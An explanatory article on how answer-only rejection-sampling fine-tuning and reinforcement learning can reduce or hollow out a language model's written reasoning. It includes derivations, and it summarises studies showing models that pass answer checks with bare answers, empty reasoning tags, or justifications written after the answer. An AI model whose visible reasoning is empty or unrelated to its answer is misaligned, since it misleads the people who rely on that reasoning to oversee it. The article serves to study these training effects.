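# How training on final answers alone can remove a language model's written reasoning

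## What is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and what does an answer-only filter check?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on its own successful attempts. Developers sample several responses from the model for each question, drop the ones that fail a filter, and train the model to imitate the rest. Where an answer key exists, as in school mathematics, the filter can simply compare the final answer with the key. An answer-only filter like this ignores the written reasoning that models usually produce before the answer, which papers also call a rationale, a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Under some conditions, models trained with such a filter, or by reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, write less and less reasoning or keep writing text that no longer contributes to the answer. Most documented cases come from reinforcement learning and ordinary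 fine-tuning, and fewer come from rejection sampling itself.

For example, a model might be given this word problem: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many are left?" One sampled response is "Six trays of 12 make 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 27. The answer is 27." Another is a bare answer, with no written reasoning before it: "The answer is 27." Both match the answer key, so both pass the filter and enter the training set on the same terms. The filter also accepts a response whose arithmetic is correct but whose method makes no sense: "6 + 12 = 18. 45 − 18 = 27. The answer is 27."

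### The loop

1. Sample *k* responses to each question from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each response, usually by looking for a fixed phrase or a box around the answer.
3. Compare it with the key. A match scores 1, anything else 0.
4. Keep the responses that scored 1 and throw the others away.
5. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses, raising the probability of every token in them, reasoning and answer alike.
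6. Go back to the first step with the new model, or stop.

The fifth step matters most here because it trains the model to reproduce the whole response, even though the filter checks only a few characters at the end.

What counts as correct depends on the task. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the final answer for mathematics and a set of test cases for programming. In chat training, the filter is often a separate model that scores the whole response, so the score can depend on the reasoning. A paper that reports using "rejection sampling" may therefore not have used an answer-only filter. Lambert (2025), in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in the field, with no canonical implementation.

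### Where the method came from

The loop descends from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed on the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow tree search (the expert) picks strong moves, a neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides the next search. In the language-model version, an answer key replaces the search. The key is a weaker expert because it checks only the last line, whereas the tree search supplied a target move for each position in the training set.

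Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to written reasoning in *STaR*. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples (ten for the commonsense questions) so that it would follow their format and reason before answering. The model wrote one response per question, and they kept the responses with the right answer. For each question it got wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the new response reached that answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J, not the previous round's model.

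On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test, GPT-J reached 72.5% accuracy with this method, against 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers directly. Without the hints, it reached 68.8%. Accuracy was much lower on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K (10.7%, against 5.8% for direct answers), and the hints made little difference.

The worked examples in the prompt made the samples more likely to include reasoning, regardless of the filter. Zelikman and colleagues report that keeping those examples in the prompt in later rounds greatly reduced how far the model's reasoning drifted from the original style. So in the first well-known version of the method, the prompt helped preserve written reasoning.

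In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the name rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) for a version with many samples and a single round. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on the worked solutions in GSM8K, sampled up to 100 new solutions per question, and then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the original solutions plus the accepted ones. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion one, but the 33-billion model did not improve. On an average question, 88.7 of its 100 samples were correct, but these included only 2.78 distinct solutions, compared with 5.25 for the smallest model.

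Their filter checked more than the final answer, though later descriptions tend to leave this out. It also rejected solutions with miscalculations and kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations. A bare answer has no equations, so under that rule at most one bare answer per question could survive. The nonsense solution to the baker's problem would still pass, because both of its sums are correct.

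Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning in *RAFT*. They sampled several replies to each chat prompt, kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest, fine-tuned on it and repeated the process. Later papers on mathematics used the name RAFT but replaced the reward model with an answer check.

Repeating the loop improves results. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a family of mathematical models, compares RFT on samples from the initial model with a version that kept sampling from the model as it trained. The two performed about equally well early in training, but the second did much better later. Repeating the loop also carries any change in how responses look into the next round's samples.

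### The objective, and what happens to wrong answers

Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the reasoning, $y$ for the model's answer and $y^*$ for the key. The model is a *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it may give. Give a response reward 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on a question is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(r,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}(y=y^*)\big],$$

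and its gradient, as Zelikman and colleagues derive it, is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(r,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}(y=y^*)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)\big].$$

This is a policy gradient, the basic quantity in a large class of reinforcement-learning methods. The term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes a response more likely, which is also the direction of ordinary imitation training. The indicator multiplies it by one or zero. Fine-tuning on the kept responses follows a sampled version of this expression, though in practice the match is approximate because training takes several steps on the same batch. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is thus reinforcement learning without negative examples, in which wrong responses lose probability only because right ones gain it.

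The term also covers $r$ and $y$ together. If the answer is right, the whole text gets the credit.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does use the failures. It came from *DeepSeekMath* and has since become a standard method for training reasoning models. For each question it samples a group of $n$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ (here $r$ with a subscript is a reward, not reasoning) and gives the $i$-th response the *advantage*

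$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

The advantage sets the sign and size of the update. Suppose the model answers the baker's problem four times, once with correct working, once with only the number 27, and twice wrongly. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The worked solution and the bare answer therefore each get an advantage of +1, and the two wrong responses get −1. If all four responses are correct, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes no reward signal.

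In the answer-based form of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* assigns this one number to every token of the response. A variant with a process reward scores individual steps instead. In the original experiments, a trained reward model produced the rewards. Answer-only training replaces that model with a check that returns 1 for an equivalent answer and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). GRPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update and usually adds a penalty for diverging from a reference model, but neither term checks whether the response contains any reasoning.

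### How much the negative examples matter

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, trained two models with several methods on the same pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. The choice of method made less difference than one might expect, at least to accuracy. RAFT and GRPO each drew four responses per question. The rewards were +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which makes no difference to RAFT because it keeps only the best-scoring responses. RAFT++ is the paper's refinement of RAFT. It corrects for changes in the policy since the samples were drawn and caps the size of the updates, as GRPO does. Reinforce is the plain policy gradient, which makes wrong answers less likely and doesn't subtract a group average. The figures are average accuracy in percent over three mathematics benchmarks.

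| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ ends within a point of GRPO on both models, and on LLaMA, plain Reinforce does worse than either version of RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer is too coarse a label for a bad response, so lowering the probability of everything in it does some damage. Their ablations on LLaMA are consistent with this, since Reinforce improved most when they dropped the questions where every response was wrong. GRPO does this automatically because the advantages there are zero.

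RAFT++ and GRPO reached similar scores. RAFT++ learned faster at first but slowed at around iteration 100, and GRPO then overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ policy, which measures how spread out its choices are, fell much more quickly. Training only on successes narrows the range of what a model writes. If bare answers were common among the early successes, this narrowing would probably make them harder to remove later, but Xiong and colleagues didn't test this. They prompted for step-by-step reasoning throughout and reported accuracy, not how much reasoning remained. The similar scores make it reasonable to treat the methods as related, but applying a finding about lost reasoning from GRPO to rejection sampling would require further evidence.

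### Summing over every possible reasoning text

There is another way to derive the same training, and it shows more exactly what the objective leaves out. Treat the reasoning as a latent variable, something that stands between question and answer and that the data never specify. The probability of the right answer is then a sum over every text the model might have written on the way. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, maximise the logarithm of that sum, which for a single question is

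$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\log\sum_{r}\pi_\theta(r\mid x)\;c(r,y^*).$$

Here $c(r,y^*)$ is 1 if the text $r$ leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise. In the multiple-choice example, the model's answer is (a) if the text ends with the sentence "The answer is (a)." A text containing only that sentence meets the condition.

The gradient is a weighted average of the directions that make each text more likely:

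$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_r \pi_\theta(r\mid x,y^*)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x),\qquad \pi_\theta(r\mid x,y^*)\propto\pi_\theta(r\mid x)\,c(r,y^*).$$

A text's weight depends only on whether it ends in the right answer and how likely the model already was to write it. The formula has no term for the text's length, whether its reasoning is valid, or whether it contains any steps at all. A model that gets the baker's problem right nine times in ten by working it out has the same $\mathcal{L}$ as one that gets it right just as often by writing only 27.

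The objective favours texts that end in the correct answer but doesn't distinguish among them. When written reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, shifting probability towards texts that contain it raises the sum. The gap between 60.0% and 72.5% on CommonsenseQA suggests that reasoning often does help. Selecting on answers can therefore make a model reason more or less often.

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, connect this objective to the loop through expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. Sampling responses and keeping the correct ones approximates the distribution $\pi_\theta(r\mid x,y^*)$, and fine-tuning on them is the maximization step. Yao, Hao and colleagues also point out that drawing the same number of samples for every question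 introduces a bias, because easy questions supply most of the accepted responses. A bare answer is presumably also most likely to succeed on these questions.

Their formal set-up makes the answer depend on the reasoning alone, with no direct path from question to answer. A correct answer with no reasoning doesn't fit this set-up, because empty reasoning carries no information about trays or rolls. A real network can still attend to the question when it writes the answer, so it has the direct path that the equations leave out.

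### Three ways to lose the reasoning

A response may contain no reasoning at all, as in the response that is just 27. Many recent models put their reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, and a model may also produce both tags with nothing between them. A program that checks only for the tags will pass that response. Researchers can catch both failures by measuring the valid reasoning rate, which is the share of responses that contain a complete, non-empty reasoning trace that can be separated from the answer.

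That rate misses cases where the model still writes full-length reasoning but its answer no longer depends on it. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with STaR might in effect choose an answer immediately and then write a justification for it, and that their training does not rule this out. Multiple choice makes the problem worse, because a guess on CommonsenseQA is right about one time in five regardless of the reasoning that precedes it.

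They also saw reasoning decay under rejection-sampling fine-tuning. When they sampled at higher temperatures, such as 0.5 or 0.7, to collect more correct answers, the added randomness meant that more of those answers came with faulty reasoning. On arithmetic, the working that the model learned to write became meaningless, and the model stopped improving. Yuan and colleagues also sampled at 0.7 and saw gains, but they used stronger models and a filter that checked the calculations. Reasoning doesn't always decay at the usual settings either. In a small comparison on questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after STaR training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's reasoning above the untrained model's.

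Faulty reasoning is different from reasoning the model didn't use, though, and readers can't always tell them apart from the text. In the baker's problem, 6 + 12 = 18 is the wrong thing to compute, but the subtraction that follows does yield 27, so the model may well have used this reasoning. Even a flawless solution can be unused if the model would have output 27 without it. To find out, researchers have to remove or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

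## Why can selecting on correct answers reduce written reasoning?

An answer-only filter accepts any response with a correct final answer, whether it is a bare answer or a worked solution. If a model's bare answers pass more often than its worked solutions, the accepted data will contain a larger share of bare answers than the model originally wrote. Training on that data then makes bare answers more common. A short calculation shows how fast this could happen under simplified assumptions, but it is not an experimental result.

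### The odds rule

Suppose a model writes reasoning before its answer with probability $p$, and is then right at rate $a$. Otherwise it gives a bare answer, which is right at rate $b$. Among all its responses, a share $pa$ is reasoned and correct, and a share $(1-p)b$ is bare and correct. The filter discards everything else. If fine-tuning fits the accepted data exactly, the new probability of reasoning is

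$$p'=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of reasoning by $a/b$, so only the ratio of the two accuracies matters. Accuracies of 6% and 8% have the same effect as 60% and 80%, although the weaker model needs ten times as many samples to fill the same training set.

A model that reasons in 90% of its responses might be correct 60% of the time when it reasons ($a=0.6$) and 80% of the time when it doesn't ($b=0.8$). Out of 100 responses, 90 contain reasoning and 54 of those are correct, while 8 of the 10 without reasoning are correct. Keeping only the correct responses leaves a training set of 62, of which 87% contain reasoning. The odds of reasoning start at 9 and fall by a quarter each round.

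| Rounds completed | Odds of reasoning | Responses with reasoning | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 90.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 2.85 | 74.0% | 65.2% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 47.4% | 70.5% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 22.2% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 0.09 | 8.3% | 78.3% |

After eight rounds, fewer than half of the responses contain reasoning. Accuracy rises throughout, so developers who track only accuracy would see nothing wrong. With these two rates, the model would be most accurate if it stopped reasoning altogether. A single round, as in the RFT experiments of Yuan and colleagues, would only reduce the share of responses with reasoning from 90% to 87%.

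The calculation treats whether to reason as a single choice near the start of the response. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some support for this simplification. It finds that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's token choices, and these changes cluster at points where the model's choice between lines of reasoning was uncertain.

### The same pressure in reinforcement learning

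Policy-gradient training pushes in the same direction at a different speed. Average accuracy is $pa+(1-p)b$. Its slope with respect to the log-odds of reasoning, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is

$$p(1-p)(a-b).$$

This expression depends on the difference between the two accuracies, not their ratio, and it is small when either kind of response is rare. At $p=0.99$ the slope is about a twenty-fifth of its value at $p=0.5$. If a model almost always reasons, its rate of reasoning would therefore fall slowly at first and then faster.

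The same pressure also occurs outside language models. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) describes a population in which each member picks another at random and copies it with a probability equal to the other's payoff. The population then follows the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. With two types, that equation is $\dot p=p(1-p)(a-b)$, a continuous-time analogue of the odds rule.

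Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of selection in language models. They trained models with PPO, an older algorithm similar to GRPO, on number puzzles, long arithmetic and difficult mathematics problems. They sorted the responses by reasoning pattern, such as checking each inequality as it came or checking them all at the end. Training shifted the models towards patterns with higher success rates, while the success rate of a given pattern sometimes hardly changed. The patterns were different ways of writing out the reasoning, so the experiment supports the selection mechanism but doesn't show that it can favour answers without reasoning.

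Their theory assumes fixed success rates, as the odds rule does, and adds the usual penalty for diverging from a reference model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of reasoning by $e^{(a-b)/\beta}$. For the model in the table, which has a 20-point accuracy gap, a $\beta$ of 0.2 would leave reasoning in 77% of responses and a $\beta$ of 0.05 would leave it in 14%. A strong enough penalty can therefore preserve reasoning, but Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical value, which would leave practically none.

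They also prove that training can be very slow when the best pattern starts rare and a second-best pattern is already better than average. This can't happen with only two patterns, because the average always lies above the worse one. It can happen with three, and the odds rule shows how this might affect written reasoning. Suppose a model reasons carefully in 2% of responses (95% correct), reasons carelessly in 78% (50% correct) and gives bare answers in 20% (75% correct). Each round multiplies each share by its accuracy and rescales the total to 100%. Bare answers first displace careless reasoning, reaching 57% of responses after seven rounds. Careful reasoning then overtakes them and reaches 77% by round 15. A developer who stopped at round seven would see less reasoning than at the start, even though the most accurate pattern was still growing.

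### Equal accuracy and random drift

If $a=b$, the odds rule multiplies by one and nothing changes on average. The share of reasoning still moves, because each round trains on a finite sample. This too is a derivation. With $N$ accepted responses, the share in the training set varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For $p=0.9$ and 1,000 accepted responses, the standard deviation after one round is just under one percentage point. Each round starts from the proportion the previous one produced, so the errors accumulate, and after 100 rounds the standard deviation is about nine points. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift. It ends only when one kind of response has disappeared. If a training set contains no reasoning, a model that fits it exactly will never write any again. Starting from 90% of responses with reasoning, the chance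 that reasoning eventually disappears is 10%.

Drift is too slow to explain a sudden collapse in a large training run. With 100,000 accepted responses, one round changes the share that contain written reasoning by about a tenth of a percentage point. But if responses with and without reasoning are equally accurate, the reward doesn't restore lost reasoning, so even a weak pressure from elsewhere in the training could determine whether the model keeps writing it.

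### Easy questions

Both kinds of response usually succeed on easy questions. Rejection sampling keeps these successes in roughly the proportions in which the model already writes them, which dilutes the effect of harder questions. If the model is equally likely to reason on every question, the factor for the whole training set is the average of $a$ over questions divided by the average of $b$.

Easy questions slow the loss of reasoning when reasoning hurts accuracy. Suppose the model always answers half the questions correctly, with or without reasoning, and on the other half has the earlier accuracies of 0.6 with reasoning and 0.8 without. The factor is then 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and reasoning takes 19 rounds to fall below half instead of eight. If 90% of the questions are easy, the factor is 0.98 and the fall takes 107 rounds. A training set full of easy questions also removes most of the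 incentive to reason when reasoning helps. If reasoning triples accuracy on the hard questions, from 0.2 to 0.6, making 90% of the set easy reduces the factor from 3 to 1.04.

GRPO treats these questions differently, because a group whose responses are all correct has no effect on the policy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large-scale reinforcement-learning system, reports that such groups become steadily more common during training. The system therefore keeps sampling questions until every group in the batch has at least one right and one wrong response. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability that all $G$ responses in a group are correct as $q^G$, where $q$ is the probability that the model answers the question correctly. A question with 95% accuracy therefore produces an all-correct group 81% of the time in groups of four, but only 44%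 of the time in groups of 16.

So in GRPO, only the contested questions determine the direction of training. On each one, the expected update favours whichever kind of response is more accurate. Easy questions only make the combined update smaller, and *DAPO*'s resampling removes even that effect. Adding easy questions to a dataset should therefore slow the loss of reasoning less under GRPO than under rejection sampling. This prediction follows from the derivation and holds only if the easy questions are equally easy with and without reasoning.

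### A test where reasoning wins

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) tested the selection rule in a case where reasoning has the advantage. The task was parity, in which the model is given $d$ bits, each written as +1 or −1, and has to output their product. A long training example contains the running product after each bit, and a short one contains only the final product. For the bits −1, +1, −1, −1, the long version is −1, −1, +1, −1, and the short version is −1. Each example was long with probability $p$ and short otherwise.

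The long version is easy to learn because each step multiplies the previous result by one more bit. The short version requires the model to predict the whole product at once, and researchers believe neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn this. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this mixture, with 256 fresh examples per step for 50,000 steps. At $d=50$, the models learned to write long responses with probability $p$ and got them right. Otherwise they guessed the answer and were right half the time. Average accuracy under ordinary sampling was therefore $(1+p)/2$.

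With greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely next token, models gave short answers and did no better than chance when the share of long examples in their training data, $p$, was below about a third. Above that threshold, they wrote long responses and were always right.

The threshold follows from the probabilities of the first two tokens. A long response begins with the first bit, $x_1$, and half of the short ones begin with the same bit by coincidence, so $x_1$ is the most likely first token for any positive $p$. After writing $x_1$, the model continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$. Continuing is more likely than stopping only when $p$ exceeds 1/3.

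The second stage was reinforcement learning, for which Tsilivis and colleagues compared two rewards:

- The end-to-end reward checks only the last token before the end of the response, so it is an answer-only reward.
- The chain-of-thought reward accepts either a fully correct sequence of running products or a correct bare answer.

Even the stricter reward accepts a response without reasoning. It rejects a response whose written steps are wrong but whose final answer happens to be correct. In parity, for example, two wrong steps can cancel out and still give the right product.

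Tsilivis and colleagues started from models trained with $p=0.25$ at $d=50$ and applied STaR, Reinforce and GRPO. Within a few iterations, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% and response length rose from 1 to 50. The main exception was STaR with the answer-only reward and a high sampling temperature, which trained unstably. They attribute this to the lack of negative rewards and to how little information the reward carries. Of their settings, this one is closest to the rejection-sampling loop with an answer-only filter.

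The odds rule predicts the direction and, roughly, the speed. Here $a=1$ and $b=1/2$, so the odds of reasoning double each round, and the new share is

$$p_{n+1}=\frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}.$$

Tsilivis and colleagues derive the same recurrence for STaR with the chain-of-thought reward. If the share starts at 25%, one round raises it to 40%, which is already above the threshold for greedy decoding. Reaching the threshold takes four rounds from 5% and nine from 0.1%.

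### What the theorems prove

Two theorems establish this behaviour for a simpler model, a chain of linear predictors with one for each output position. The first shows that after training on the original mixture, the model writes correct long responses with probability close to $p$ and correct short ones with probability close to $(1-p)/2$. It also shows that greedy decoding fails when $p$ is below the 1/3 threshold.

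The second covers STaR. Starting below the threshold, the model writes only long, correct responses under greedy decoding after a number of rounds

$$n^*=O\!\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right).$$

Because of the doubling, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as long examples become rarer. If they are ten times rarer, training needs about three more rounds. As long as their share doesn't shrink faster than some power of $1/d$, the procedure learns parity in a number of steps polynomial in $d$.

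The theorem allows each round to fit its data with an error of size $\varepsilon$. After $n$ rounds, the share may then differ from the recurrence by an amount of order $2^n\varepsilon$. By the last round, $2^n$ is of the same order as $(1-p)/p$, so the theorem keeps the total error bounded by requiring $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than a constant times $p/(1-p)$. Each round must therefore fit its data more precisely when the reasoning is rarer at the start.

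These guarantees apply to the chain-of-thought reward. For the answer-only reward, the evidence is experimental.

### Three kinds of response

In an appendix experiment that comes close to testing the case of equal accuracy, Tsilivis and colleagues added medium-length examples that skip roughly half of the running products. They used $d=15$, with long and medium examples at 10% each. After 5,000 training steps, the model could solve the long form but not the medium one, and reinforcement learning then left almost only long responses. After 50,000 steps, it could solve both, and reinforcement learning kept a mixture of the two at 100% accuracy. The odds rule predicts this mixture, since two equally accurate forms have no advantage over each other and both displace the guesses.

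Rewarding accuracy alone didn't push the model to drop steps it no longer needed. When Tsilivis and colleagues also penalized length, the later model became accurate and its outputs got shorter. With the same penalty, training that started from the earlier model failed, because that model couldn't yet solve the medium form.

### Multiplication and school mathematics

Parity is an unusually favourable case for written reasoning, because the working is always right and a bare answer is right only half the time. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models from scratch to multiply two numbers, again on a mixture of full working and bare answers, then applied GRPO with an answer-only reward. A blind guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in ten billion tries, so $a/b$ is enormous and nearly every accepted response contains the working. With working in a quarter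 of the examples, greedy accuracy rose from about 0% to 100%, and responses grew longer. The hardest setting, seven-digit numbers with working in 10% of examples, failed on all three random seeds. Those models had never learned to use the working, so reinforcement learning had no successful reasoning to select.

Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on half of the GSM8K training questions, removing the worked solution from 95% of them, and then ran GRPO on the other half. The model soon matched the accuracy of one fine-tuned on complete solutions, and its responses grew longer as it did. It then kept improving, but its reasoning no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. They think this reasoning came from pretraining.

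The reward in this experiment included points for formatting as well as for correct answers. A response received 5 points for each of two tags, 20 for a correct answer anywhere in the response and 100 for a correct answer in the right place. At the first step of reinforcement learning, most of the 32 responses to a sample question had only a few words or a placeholder where the reasoning should have been. In one, the reasoning was "could not solve the problem", but the answer was right and the response received 100 points. By step 118, the model consistently wrote worked solutions. The tag points are unlikely to have caused this growth in reasoning, since a response with nothing before the closing reasoning tag could still earn all ten.

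A large $a/b$ can't increase a behaviour that the model almost never samples, so the starting share of responses with reasoning mattered. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained a solution, reasoning grew from almost every checkpoint, and accuracy stayed low for the two exceptions. When no examples contained a solution, only two checkpoints reached good accuracy, and their responses did not get longer.

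Two instruction-tuned Llama models showed similar results on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, but this evidence is weaker. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that Meta had already trained those models heavily on MATH. They also cut off the reported curves before the runs collapsed, and they attribute the collapse to a high learning rate.

In all of these experiments, $a$ was above $b$. They show that selecting on answers can spread reasoning quickly, but they don't test the case where $a$ is below $b$, for which the same arithmetic predicts a loss of reasoning.

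### What the rule leaves out

The two accuracies don't stay fixed. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) measured selection and improvement separately in *Select and Improve*. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do modular arithmetic with relabelled digits, using worked examples of two strategies, working forward from the start and working backward from the result. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which suits the forward strategy, and others asked for the unknown starting value, which suits the backward one. They then trained the model on longer problems using GRPO, with a reward based only on the final answer.

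A model that could use both strategies improved from 47.0% to 95.7% accuracy. It learned which strategy to use within about 40 training steps, but took longer to get better at carrying them out. A model that could use only the backward strategy improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems suited to that strategy, but stayed near 12% on the others.

Both strategies involve written reasoning, so extending this to bare answers is an inference. If training also shifts a model toward bare answers faster than it improves the model's reasoning, the model could abandon reasoning that would have become the better choice with practice. In the earlier example, reasoning starts at 60% accuracy and bare answers at 80%. Reasoning might have reached 95%, but a model that has stopped reasoning no longer generates the attempts it would need to improve. Bare answers can also become more accurate. On parity with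 only 11 or 12 bits, some of the models trained by Tsilivis and colleagues eventually learned to give the product directly, and from then on reasoning had no accuracy advantage.

The rule also uses one value of $p$ for every question. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the choice of strategy can depend on the problem. When they made 50%, 75% or 90% of the training problems suitable for the forward strategy, the share of responses using it ended up close to that percentage. A model could therefore drop its reasoning on questions where bare answers do better and keep it elsewhere, and an average over all questions would hide these opposite trends. But they also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning always settled on a single output format, which was not always the most accurate one. So a preference for bare answers learned on one kind of question might also carry over to another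 where reasoning helps.

Selection can also fail to favour the more accurate response when the samples don't match the model's own probabilities. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes common choices even more common. If the choice to reason came down to one token with two options, a temperature of 0.7 would raise odds of 9 in favour of reasoning to about 23. With $a/b=0.75$, the accepted data would then have odds of about 17, so reasoning would spread despite being less accurate. By the same derivation, reasoning takes over if its starting share is above about 66%, and otherwise bare answers do. Real models can begin their reasoning with many different words, which makes this boundary less definite, but a format could still take over because it was common at the start.

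## What makes written reasoning costly to the learner?

Training can favour short responses even when they are no more accurate than long ones. This can happen when developers discount delayed rewards, average the loss in a way that gives short responses more weight, cut responses off at a token limit, or penalize length directly. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't require any of these choices, but training runs often include at least one.

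### Discounting

Many reinforcement-learning methods multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step that passes before the reward arrives. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, asked when an agent trained this way would learn to think before acting. They extended the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. Their "thought MDP" adds a thought state $\tau$ to the environment state $s$. At each step, the agent takes one of two kinds of action:

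- An environment action can change $s$ and earn a reward, but leaves $\tau$ as it was.
- A thought action changes $\tau$, leaves $s$ as it was and earns nothing.

The agent's policy depends on both $s$ and $\tau$, so a thought can change what the agent does next. In a language model, the tokens the grader checks are environment actions and the reasoning tokens are thought actions. In the baker's problem, "Six trays of 12 make 72 rolls" is a series of thought actions and 27 is an environment action.

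Their Proposition 4 states that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy takes $k$ thought actions in state $s$ and only then acts, by which time its thought state is $\tilde\tau$. Its expected discounted reward, or value, at the start is

$$v(s,\tau)=\gamma^k\,v(s,\tilde\tau).$$

The policy could instead do immediately what it would have done after thinking. It would then collect the same reward $k$ steps earlier, so the original policy wasn't optimal. (The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might keep thinking to put off a loss.)

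If a model is right 90% of the time after three thought steps, a discount factor of 0.9 per step reduces its expected reward from 0.9 to $0.9\times0.9^3\approx0.66$. Answering immediately would therefore earn more expected reward, even if the model were then right only 70% of the time.

Theorem 5 explains why thinking can emerge anyway. It concerns policy iteration, which repeatedly estimates the value of the current policy and then switches to the best available action in each state. If this procedure replaces an environment action with a thought leading from $\tau$ to $\tau'$, then $v(s,\tau')>v(s,\tau)$, meaning the policy must already behave better in the new thought state. The proof gives a stronger condition, $\gamma\,v(s,\tau')>v(s,\tau)$, because thinking delays reward by one step and so discounts it by $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, one thought must raise the value by more than 11%.

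Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten states and a goal at the right end. The agent starts with two thought states, one in which it always walks away from the goal and one in which it always walks towards it. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the bad thought state first thinks, which switches it to the good one, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks directly when the goal is near but still thinks first when the goal is far. After ten rounds, it no longer thinks. Thinking gave the agent early access to behaviour it already had, but only delayed it once it had learned to behave that way without thinking.

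Thinking lasted longer in their second experiment, in which they trained a small transformer with Reinforce to visit two corners of a grid in order. Pretraining had taught it to head for a corner after outputting that corner's letter. Thought actions fell from about 30% of its steps to about 15%, or two per episode, and stayed there.

### When thinking costs nothing, or is unavoidable

Answer-only training of language models often uses no discount. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the expected return is then the probability of a correct answer. With $\gamma=1$, thinking does not reduce the return, so the argument behind Proposition 4 shows only that an equally accurate answer without thinking earns the same reward. The basic rejection-sampling loop also has no discount.

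The proof also assumes that the policy can output the best action in any state without preparation. A language model does a limited amount of computation before each token, so it may be unable to produce the answer in one step. Hanna and Corrado asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers. The models were right 0% to 7% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and 28% to 96% of the time when the prompt already contained the partial sums. These partial sums were correct and left only one addition to do, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models would have gained from writing their own working.

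In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) used ordinary fine-tuning to train Llama 3.2 1B on an enlarged version of GSM8K. The model reached 57.1% accuracy with written reasoning but only 26.5% without it. A model like this may be unable to learn the direct policy that is optimal according to Proposition 4.

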